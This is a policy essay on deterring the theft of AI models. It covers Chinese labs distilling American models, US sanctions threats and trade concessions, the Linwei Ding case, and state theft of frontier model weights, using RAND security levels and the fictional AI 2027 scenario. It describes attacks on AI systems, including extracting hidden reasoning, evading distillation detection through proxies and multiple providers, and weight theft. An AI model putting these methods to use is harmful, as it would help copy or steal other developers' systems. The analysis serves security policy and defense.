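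Fedasiuk agrees that the outputs have no copyright and that every AI lab uses distillation, but he thinks trade secret law fits the case better than Sokhansanj thinks. He argues that the secret is the pattern of behavior spread across millions of conversations, which nobody could extract without copying on a huge scale. Sokhansanj conceded in July that the argument would be stronger if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. The September advisory weakens Sokhansanj's position because the agencies listed reasoning extraction among the companies' methods. OpenAI has also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract hidden reasoning.

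Critics can also accuse American developers of hypocrisy. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. Fedasiuk replies that Anthropic had to answer for its conduct in an American court, while no court can make Moonshot pay.

The legal dispute affects deterrence because a government can more easily punish an act that other countries recognize as an offense. The theft of model weights would be far less disputed, because a spy would have to break into the company or recruit an insider, and would take all of the model's abilities at once.

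Someone stealing a model's weights would need to succeed only once, whereas a distiller has to return for the new abilities of each American model, giving the developer another chance to notice and block the copying. So even complete success against distillation would be weak evidence of how well a company could protect its weights. Distillation is better evidence of how the United States responds after it has found the culprit. Many of the same officials, with the same sanctions and the same worries about trade, would have to decide how to punish a theft of weights, though they might act more firmly over a graver loss.

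### The threats of April to July 2026

On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted American models, and would create a public list of them. The Commerce Department would then decide whether to add them to its Entity List of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to.

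The next day the White House released a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The administration promised to share intelligence with the companies and help them coordinate their defenses. It committed only to "explore a range of measures" for punishment. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

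Just Security defended the discretion in both documents. A president who can postpone or drop sanctions has something to bargain with, and a company that stops copying can escape punishment. That meets Schelling's condition that a punishment must be avoidable. But discretion also lets a president spare a country he needs, as American presidents spared Pakistan for most of the 1980s.

The most direct threat came on July 21, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft" and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection.

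The United States does not appear to have followed through. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that it had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. The September advisory recommended defenses to American companies but no penalties for Chinese ones. There is no public sign that the United States had penalized any developer for distillation by early December. Z.AI had been on the Entity List since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, but the Commerce Department put it there for helping to modernize the Chinese military.

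There is also little sign that the threats changed Moonshot's behavior. In late November a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had started distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to copy. If that is right, Moonshot was adding new targets four months after Bessent's threat.

### Penalties shelved for the sake of trade

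Chinese companies had good reason to doubt Bessent. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had paused plans to sanction China over the Salt Typhoon spying operation. Officials feared that sanctions would damage a trade framework the two countries had agreed to in October. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* noted that the administration had still made no public response to the intrusions, although the hackers had reportedly broken into the phones of President Trump and Vice President Vance.

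Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their stance on China during economic negotiations, and that indictments, visa restrictions and cyberattacks were still available. He thought it would be unfortunate if the pause turned out to be more than a short-term tactic.

A second case became public in June 2026, this time involving one of the companies accused of distillation. Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025. The administration had not published the additions because it was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The committee's approval normally leads to a listing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese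 firms*.

The committee had considered these companies for the security risks they posed, not for distillation. A senior State Department official had said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The delay let DeepSeek escape a penalty that officials had already approved on security grounds, so it does not show that Washington thought distillation too minor to punish.

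The report also came out only five weeks before Bessent's threat, and the Chinese press covered it the same day. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the delay "a positive signal" for relations. Anyone at a Chinese lab who read it could see that the administration was holding back a milder penalty than the sanctions Bessent later threatened.

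Just Security warned that China's most serious retaliation against American penalties would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, since the United States has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The trade truce suspended, until November 2026, a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones. Without that rule, listed firms could continue operating through new subsidiaries, and some had set them up within weeks.

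These decisions partly fit the argument that deterrence collapses when the stakes are high, because the United States avoided penalties that might provoke retaliation. But China's power to retaliate came from minerals and trade, and had little to do with AI. Washington held back in the same way over the APT10 hackers in 2018, and might have done so over stolen designs for solar panels.

### What happened to Linwei Ding

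The United States did punish one theft of AI technology, by a software engineer at Google. In 2022 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. He later founded his own AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Police arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

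In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote of helping China reach internationally competitive computing power. But the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) and thought the evidence fell short of proving that Ding had colluded with Beijing.

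The ruling removed the charges with the heaviest penalties, since each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each of the remaining counts up to ten. Ding is appealing his conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in Chinese startups. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or profit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The department first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The October sanctions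 forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The United States can carry out a threat to punish AI theft when it has the thief in custody and the businesses involved are small. Even then, the sanctions came more than four years after the first uploads. A criminal conviction is a real penalty for an engineer, but some will risk it for a stake in a successful AI company. The Chinese government lost nothing, and the judge's ruling suggests that it is hard to prove in court that a thief was working for a state.

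### What slowed the copying

By late 2026 the companies had made their models harder to copy. In October Anthropic introduced a safeguard, "preserved thinking", that stops users from altering conversation history, making it harder to extract the model's reasoning. According to Zhou, Anthropic also isolated its models more strictly from one another.

The first reports of delays appeared some weeks later. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot's problems with safeguards, which had led it to turn to Google and Meta, had also slowed its work.

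A new limit on Chinese labs' access to chips could add to the delays. American export controls had long kept the most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese labs could rent the same chips in other countries. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Since November 19, a Commerce Department rule has required anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data center outside the United States to get a license if the center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

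People familiar with the two companies told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

These reports rely on unnamed insiders, and a company that is running late has a reason to blame somebody else. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind Z.AI's previous release, so ordinary engineering trouble could explain part of the delay. The chip rule was only a week old, so its effects were still forecasts. Z.AI had partly switched on a data center that runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe. But Moonshot's move to Google and Meta makes the safeguards' effect easier to believe, since a lab that could still copy Claude and GPT freely would have had less reason to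 look elsewhere.

### Why this is denial

Neither the safeguards nor the chip rule punishes anyone for distillation. A safeguard can block a suspicious account before the developer knows which company is behind it, and it works even if no government acts. It lowers s, the chance of success, and raises K, the cost of the operation, in the thief's condition. The agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. A distiller who does not notice will train on worse data and gain less from copying.

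The chip rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything, so Moonshot could not escape it by closing its fake accounts. By Schelling's standard, the rule gives Moonshot no reason to stop distilling, although Chinese labs may well feel it as a punishment.

It may even give Moonshot a reason to copy more. Copied answers are worth less to a lab that lacks the chips to train on them, which lowers V, the value of the prize. But CNAS points out that a distiller produces its training data on American servers and saves its own scarce chips for other work. That saving is worth more the less computing power a lab has. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

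The safeguards slowed Moonshot but did not deter it, since it went looking for easier targets. This shows how much one company's protection depends on its competitors'. When a lab spreads its requests over several providers, each sees only part of the campaign. Cloud companies that resell the models often promise customers privacy. Amazon, for example, guarantees that its cloud service will not share users' requests or the models' answers with the developers. The developers have also been slow to share information with each other because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. NSTM-4 and the proposed Act would address some of these gaps, so their defensive provisions may matter more than their threats.

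In March 2026, Just Security argued for sanctions and dismissed private defenses as triage, because labs caught copying faced almost no consequences. The November reports are evidence against part of this judgment. Labs that were caught still faced almost no consequences, but they were finding it harder to copy.

### The case for sanctions anyway

Fedasiuk accepts that the labs that own the models are the first line of defense, and he calls their public interfaces "embarrassingly porous". He also accepts that sanctions will not stop a determined company, which can launder its requests through middlemen in other countries. He still wants them because he thinks they would raise the cost of copying and reduce its scale.

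The thief's condition does not cover this possibility because it treats theft as all or nothing. That assumption fits the theft of weights, but a distiller chooses how much to take. Suppose the first million exchanges with an American model are worth $10 million to a lab, the next million $8 million, and each further million $2 million less than the one before. If a million exchanges cost $3 million in proxies and fees, the lab will buy four million. If sanctions on the middlemen raise the cost to $7 million, the lab will still copy the model but will buy only two million exchanges.

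Fedasiuk proposes putting middlemen on the Entity List, as the Commerce Department already does with companies that help divert restricted goods. This would work mainly through denial, since it would leave the labs with slower and more expensive channels. Sanctions on the labs themselves would be a form of punishment, which could cut a lab off from American cloud services, American investors and the Western business customers that Chinese developers most want to win. Sanctions could not undo the release of a model whose weights the lab had already published, so they would be useful for discouraging the next campaign.

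He attaches conditions to this. The government should be able to verify a distillation campaign independently, because most of the evidence so far has come from the companies that say they were copied. It should punish fraud, not technical success, and leave alone labs that train on the open internet or on models whose owners permit distillation. Without such limits, a Chinese company might reasonably conclude that Washington would sanction it for being good at AI, no matter how it behaved.

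Sokhansanj is more doubtful and thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. The events of 2026 cannot settle the disagreement, because the United States only threatened the sanctions that Fedasiuk recommends and withheld even lesser penalties.

Moonshot would be a better test of deterrence. It rents foreign computing power and wants foreign customers, so it resembles the states in Miller's study that avoided nuclear programs because they had too much to lose. The Chinese government depends far less on foreign computing power and customers, and it could respond to sanctions by restricting mineral exports, which no AI lab can do.

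## The imagined theft of a decisive AI model

There is no public evidence that any government has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) counted one case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model's weights leaked irreversibly, but neither model could have decided a contest between great powers.

Anyone asking whether threats could prevent a decisive theft therefore has to rely on forecasts. A forecast cannot show how a government would behave, but readers can check its assumptions against events. Some of the predicted dates had passed by December 2026.

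### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* made the best-known case that no penalty would deter such a theft. He argued that once rival governments understood how decisive superintelligence would be, AI would become the first priority of every intelligence agency, and they would "pay any cost" to get inside the American labs. He imagined China spending billions of dollars and assigning thousands of people to the job. In the thief's condition, this means V exceeds any cost or penalty the victim could impose.

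Aschenbrenner did not think every frontier model was worth such an effort. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China. His worst case was the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, just as such models were about to start improving AI very quickly. Even a country that had been far behind could use copies of the stolen model as researchers and build superintelligence. The United States would lose its lead, and both countries would race ahead with no time for safety, because a lead of even a few months might bring a decisive military advantage.

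Almost all the defenses he proposed were forms of denial, such as isolated data centers, strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff. The main exception was the government's power to threaten leakers with prison. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights if they were its top priority, even after a company's best crash effort. Reducing the chance of theft to a single-digit percentage would take something like a government project. Even that chance is well above the 0.3% needed to deter the theft of a $100 billion prize in the earlier example.

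"Any cost" is probably an exaggeration. Moscow cut contact with its best atomic spies when it feared exposure, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up their bomb programs rather than lose American protection. But Aschenbrenner's argument still holds if the stolen model would be worth more than the penalties the United States is likely to impose, which is easy to believe given the American record on distillation.

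### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast that includes a theft of this kind. The story involves two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. The team, which includes a former OpenAI researcher and a leading forecaster, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its members have since said that they do not know when AI will reach the abilities in the story and that their median estimates were somewhat later than 2027.

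In the story, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one, by which time OpenBrain's defenses may be too strong. Denial can therefore backfire, because a thief who expects better security next year has a reason to steal now.

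By early 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of its research on algorithms. OpenBrain shows it to the American government, which considers taking over the company but only adds security requirements, and these come too late. Chinese leaders recognize Agent-2's importance and order its theft. OpenBrain detects the theft, which bears unmistakable signs of a state operation, and tells the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it has not prepared well enough.

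The president sends military and intelligence staff to help guard OpenBrain and authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage. By then China has gathered 40% of its AI computing power at one site, cut the site off from outside networks and restricted what each employee can see. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

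The United States never makes a threat that could deter the theft. China's leaders worry about timing and the chance of success, and the punishment comes only afterward. In the thief's condition, a and r are close to 1, but C is small because China has protected itself against the obvious retaliation. We therefore can't tell from the story whether China would have held back if the United States had clearly threatened something it valued more. The story does suggest that a thief can weaken a threat of sabotage by strengthening its defenses first.

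The theft also helps China less than Aschenbrenner's worst case suggests, keeping it in the race but not putting it ahead. By August 2027 DeepCent has adapted Agent-2 and put it to work, but still moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. OpenBrain has newer models, and the United States has caught the last Chinese spy at the company. Some Chinese officials want to try another theft, while others want to move against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips.

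*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* includes a very similar theft, again by China when it is six months behind. Both scenarios come from the same group, so the second is not independent support for the first.

### What the thief still needs

According to RAND, a criminal who has stolen a model's weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture to misuse it, and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

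A state that wants to overtake the model's owner needs much more computing power, because AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a later model, Agent-3, and 25% for experiments. A thief with a small fraction of OpenBrain's chips could still run thousands of artificial researchers, but they would spend much of their time waiting for results.

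Anthropic calls chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. It attributes the strength of Chinese models to talented people, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. It benefits from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but Moonshot's dependence on rented foreign chips supports Anthropic's view.

The thief also needs engineers who can run and improve an unfamiliar system. China has them, but few other countries do. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal algorithms from American companies, but Russia can do little with them because it has no major AI project. Stolen weights would be more useful to such a country, since it could at least run the model, but it would struggle to build a successor.

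The need for secrecy limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. If a Chinese company sold access to it, the owner might recognize it, for example by its watermarks. A government could avoid this by keeping the model for military work and research, but it would lose the commercial income. Even then, it could not count on secrecy for long. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expected the American government to learn of such a theft within a month.

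### How fast a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is most valuable on the day of the theft. A separate RAND report on AI algorithms found that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train would cost about $500 million eight months later and $250 million after sixteen months, even if chips got no cheaper. A would-be thief could wait and build an equivalent model for less, but by then its rival would have a better one.

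The methods behind a model may be worth more to a thief than the model itself, because they also help train the next one. Aschenbrenner thought America's algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and that in 2024 they mattered even more than weights. Methods are also harder to guard, since they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories, while a company can keep the weights on a few protected servers.

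The value of stolen weights also depends on what the thief could get without stealing. Any government can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far these models trailed the best commercial models. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of benchmark results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

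If that lag stays the same, stealing Fable 5.2 would save a thief about three months, or only two if the thief needed a month to get the model working well.

This may be too low. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private ones may be a better guide. As Raschka notes, the labs may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. A spy would probably want an unreleased model, and stealing one could save considerably more than three months.

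Even so, the thief would save only months, while Pakistan may have saved many years by stealing centrifuge designs. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI progress became much faster than it has been.

### How automated research would change the sum

Suppose a thief is three months behind the model's owner, and both progress at the same steady pace. If the thief steals the owner's best model, it catches up and saves three months.

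If the model triples the pace of the owner's research, the owner makes 18 months of progress in the next six months, measured at the old pace. Without the theft, the thief makes only six months of progress and falls 15 months behind. With the stolen model, the thief starts level but moves at half the owner's pace because it has fewer chips, as in *AI 2027*. It makes nine months of progress and ends up nine months behind.

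The theft now gains the thief six months of progress instead of three, and the gain grows over time. But the thief still falls behind. The example probably overstates the benefit of stealing, because the thief's own models would soon speed up its research too. If the thief had as many chips as the owner, though, the stolen model could let it keep up, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's worst case.

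Automated research therefore makes theft more valuable and a shortage of chips more damaging. It also makes a stolen model outdated sooner, because the owner develops better ones faster. A government that expected to fall 15 months behind in half a year might steal the model even if the theft would only make it fall behind more slowly.

AI had not reached this extreme by late 2026. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that AI could not yet build its own successors without human involvement but might be able to soon. If he is right, nobody could yet have stolen the model that Aschenbrenner feared most, but governments may have little time to prepare.

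### Whether governments see the stakes as decisive

V depends on what the thief believes. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders were probably not yet convinced that AI would be decisive. In the scenario *AI 2027*, they change their minds in mid-2026 and begin bringing the country's AI research under state control.

China's conduct in 2026 does not closely match that forecast. In November, Moonshot published the weights of its best model for anyone to download, including the American military. The company was also looking for computing power in Europe. A government that expected these models to decide its survival would probably have wanted to keep them in the country.

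This is weak evidence, however. Dean expected Chinese companies to keep publishing their work until they neared the frontier, because a country that is behind gives away little that its rival lacks. Intelligence services can also act on a technology before their leaders do. Soviet intelligence officers made the atomic bomb a priority two years before Stalin did, so Chinese spies could be pursuing American model weights even if the leadership has not decided how much AI matters.

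American officials have used stronger language but have not consistently acted on it. The White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying and issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The administration was firmer about chips, but it put trade ahead of blacklisting DeepSeek.

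Both governments seem to have regarded AI as very important but not as overriding every other interest. If so, the weak response to distillation is little evidence of how they would act if they believed their survival was at stake. Threats meant to deter the theft of weights may then also work better now than they would later, because the thief still has other interests to protect.

### What it would take to stop a top-priority operation

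RAND defined five security levels for AI labs, each named for the kind of attacker it should usually stop. Dean summarizes the resources behind each kind of attack.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
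| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months and about ten people |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies running standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends on both the attacker's skill and how much it wants the target. The leading agencies carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a government came to see a model as decisive, the same hackers who had treated it as a routine target could return with a hundred times the budget.

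RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Sella Nevo, the lead author, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that a project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI program, such as China. The strictest rules would apply only to the small groups working directly on frontier models, he said, which would make SL5 less disruptive than moving a whole company into a secret laboratory. But he knew of no reliable way to ensure that nobody could extract the weights of an AI system connected to the internet, and companies earn money by offering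 models online.

Even SL5 might not deter a state that believed the stakes were decisive. Dean defines it as a 95% chance of defeating a top-priority attempt to steal the weights within two months, which leaves the thief a 5% chance of success. For a $100 billion prize, the expected gain would be $5 billion. If the operation cost $1 billion and the expected punishment stayed at $300 million, as in the earlier example, the thief would still expect a net gain of $3.7 billion. With the same odds and costs, the thief would expect a loss only if the prize were worth less than $26 billion.

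### Lab security by late 2026

Outside estimates put the labs well short of SL5. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In April 2025 Dean thought OpenAI and Anthropic were still at SL2, mainly because so many employees could work with the weights, while Google might have reached SL3. People he polled at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

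These were informed guesses, and both were old by the end of 2026, when the companies were larger and had more reason to protect their models. Even so, Dean estimated that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year even with top-priority government support. Ladish cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research might take five years, and guessed that SL5 could take up a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent this much when its competitors did not would fall behind them, so he expected commercial incentives to get most labs only to SL3 or perhaps SL4.

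On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

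The decision gives some support to Lindsay's claim that victims work harder to protect more valuable targets, because Anthropic accepted a delay for security without waiting for a theft or a government order. It also confirms that Anthropic considered its existing protection inadequate for the next model. But the six-week delay is far shorter than the year Dean thought necessary to reach SL5, and Anthropic's competitors had made no promise to wait. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might be a normal gap between training runs.

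The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than Amodei suggested. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reported that in his group's model the delay postponed dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thought the true figure was slightly higher. If that is roughly right, a lab can take time to secure a model before training it without giving up much of its lead. Permanent restrictions would slow a lab more. Aschenbrenner considered a 10% slowdown worth accepting for security, but over a year that comes to about five weeks, more than a third of the three-month lead that Raschka measured.

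Another reader of the post pointed out that better safeguards against distillation make it more important to protect the weights. A Chinese lab that can no longer copy Claude through its public interface has more reason to want the weights themselves, and Chinese intelligence could steal them more effectively than the lab could.

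## The sabotage of technology the Soviet Union stole

In the early 1980s the CIA arranged for the Soviet Union to steal American technology that would later fail. The plan was mainly meant to damage the Soviet economy, but its author also thought it could destroy Soviet trust in everything the KGB stole. Sabotage like this makes every theft less useful to a thief who can't tell good designs from bad ones, even if nobody identifies him.

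### The Soviet shopping list

The Soviet government stole Western technology through an organized procurement system. According to the U.S. Office of the Secretary of Defense's white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), designers in 12 industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. The commission compiled these into a list and divided it among the KGB, the GRU, the East European intelligence services and several civilian bodies. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for this, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980.

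Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. They brought back over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents, though about 90% of the documents they gathered each year were unclassified. The Soviets estimated that papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them five years of development. Soviet engineers copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept its part number.

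Directorate T, created in 1970, handled the KGB's share of the technology theft. Its officers abroad were known as Line X, and they often traveled with official delegations. One visitor to a Boeing plant put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In 1974 President Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful American computers to the Soviet Union, which left Line X to steal what Soviet engineers could not buy or design.

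Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet theft from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Line X brought in. Oleson (2024) writes in *Farewell Dossier* that a Frenchman with ties to French counterintelligence had once helped Vetrov hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. Vetrov later offered to spy for France, which code-named him Farewell. Weiss (1996) writes in *Duping the Soviets* that Vetrov photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents, and that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981.

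The documents named more than 200 Line X officers in the West and contained over 100 leads for identifying people those officers had recruited. They also showed what the KGB still wanted.

### Goods designed to fail

In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed a use for that list to CIA director William Casey. The United States would supply Line X with the products it was looking for, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies.

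Weiss reported that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that the Soviets installed faulty turbines on a gas pipeline, and that flawed plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defense.

There is fairly good evidence that the operation took place. The CIA published Weiss's account in its own journal, and the trade magazine *Aviation Week* had reported some of the details in 1986. Its effects are much less certain, because Weiss was praising his own idea and he named no factory and gave no figure for the damage.

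### The pipeline explosion

The most famous story about the operation is also the most doubtful. Thomas Reed, who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff, said in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted faulty software that ran a Siberian gas pipeline. In his account, as summarized in the Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, the software worked normally for a while, then reset the pumps and valves until the pressure was too high for the pipeline's joints and welds. Reed said this caused an enormous explosion in the summer of 1982. He said American satellites detected it, and the military feared a missile launch or a small nuclear device until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry. The columnist William Safire spread the story in an article that the Taipei Times (2004) reprinted.

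Reed was in a position to know, and he said the CIA had approved publication of the details, though that approval does not mean the CIA confirmed them. Weiss's own article mentions the faulty turbines but not software or an explosion. He may have had to leave those out, and he died a few months before Reed's memoir appeared.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Siberian region of Tyumen in 1982, called the story "rubbish". In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he said the only gas explosion he knew of there that year happened in April, near Tobolsk. A government commission blamed the builders, who had not weighted the pipe down in the marsh or put in a bend to let it expand and contract. The pipe rose out of the ground on a warm day, shrank in the cold that night and snapped. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 meters away, but nobody was hurt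 and workers repaired the damage in a day.

Pchelintsev had his own reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. But the dates also cast doubt on Reed's account. Weiss proposed the operation only in January 1982. By that summer, the CIA would have had to prepare the software and get it to the KGB, and Soviet engineers would have had to install it and run it long enough for the delayed fault to appear. This was possible but would have been remarkably fast.

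The satellite data or the Soviet commission's report might settle the matter, but neither seems to be public. The National Security Archive filed freedom-of-information requests for evidence and was still waiting for documents when its blog published *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013). Until such evidence appears, the explosion is a poor basis for any argument about deterrence. Even if Reed was right, the explosion could have discouraged further theft only if Soviet investigators had blamed the stolen software, but the commission Pchelintsev described blamed the builders.

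### The expulsions

The United States also used Vetrov's documents to remove the thieves. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments about Line X. According to Weiss, those governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. This was mainly deterrence by denial, since the KGB had fewer people left to steal for it.

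The Office of the Secretary of Defense was less triumphant in 1985. It mentioned mass expulsions from Paris in 1983 but still counted nearly 300 Directorate T officers abroad. It expected the Soviet Union to meet more than 5,000 requests between 1981 and 1985, well above the total for the previous five years. Many of its figures predated the expulsions, and the Pentagon had reason to stress the danger, so they do not disprove Weiss's claim. But the KGB was only one of the collectors. For several important defense industries, the GRU probably met two to ten times as many requests as the KGB, and Weiss admitted that some military intelligence officers had escaped exposure.

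The US government was also cautious about expelling Soviet diplomats, scientists and students. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) reports that the CIA feared losing access in Moscow if they had to leave.

Expulsion and sabotage also work against each other, since altered goods can reach their target only while someone is there to steal them.

### Did the Soviets know?

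The operation could deter theft only if the Soviets suspected it, and the two American insiders disagree about whether they did. Weiss wrote that the Soviets never detected the program. If he was right, it did damage without deterring any theft. Reed wrote that the Soviets eventually realized they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer trust any of it.

The KGB had reason to be suspicious by late 1983. Vetrov had gone to prison for stabbing a man to death in Moscow, and the KGB then discovered that he had been spying for France. Western governments might therefore know what the KGB was looking for. Another KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, told The Moscow Times that the Soviets checked their secret purchases thoroughly, though he did not say that they had found any sabotage.

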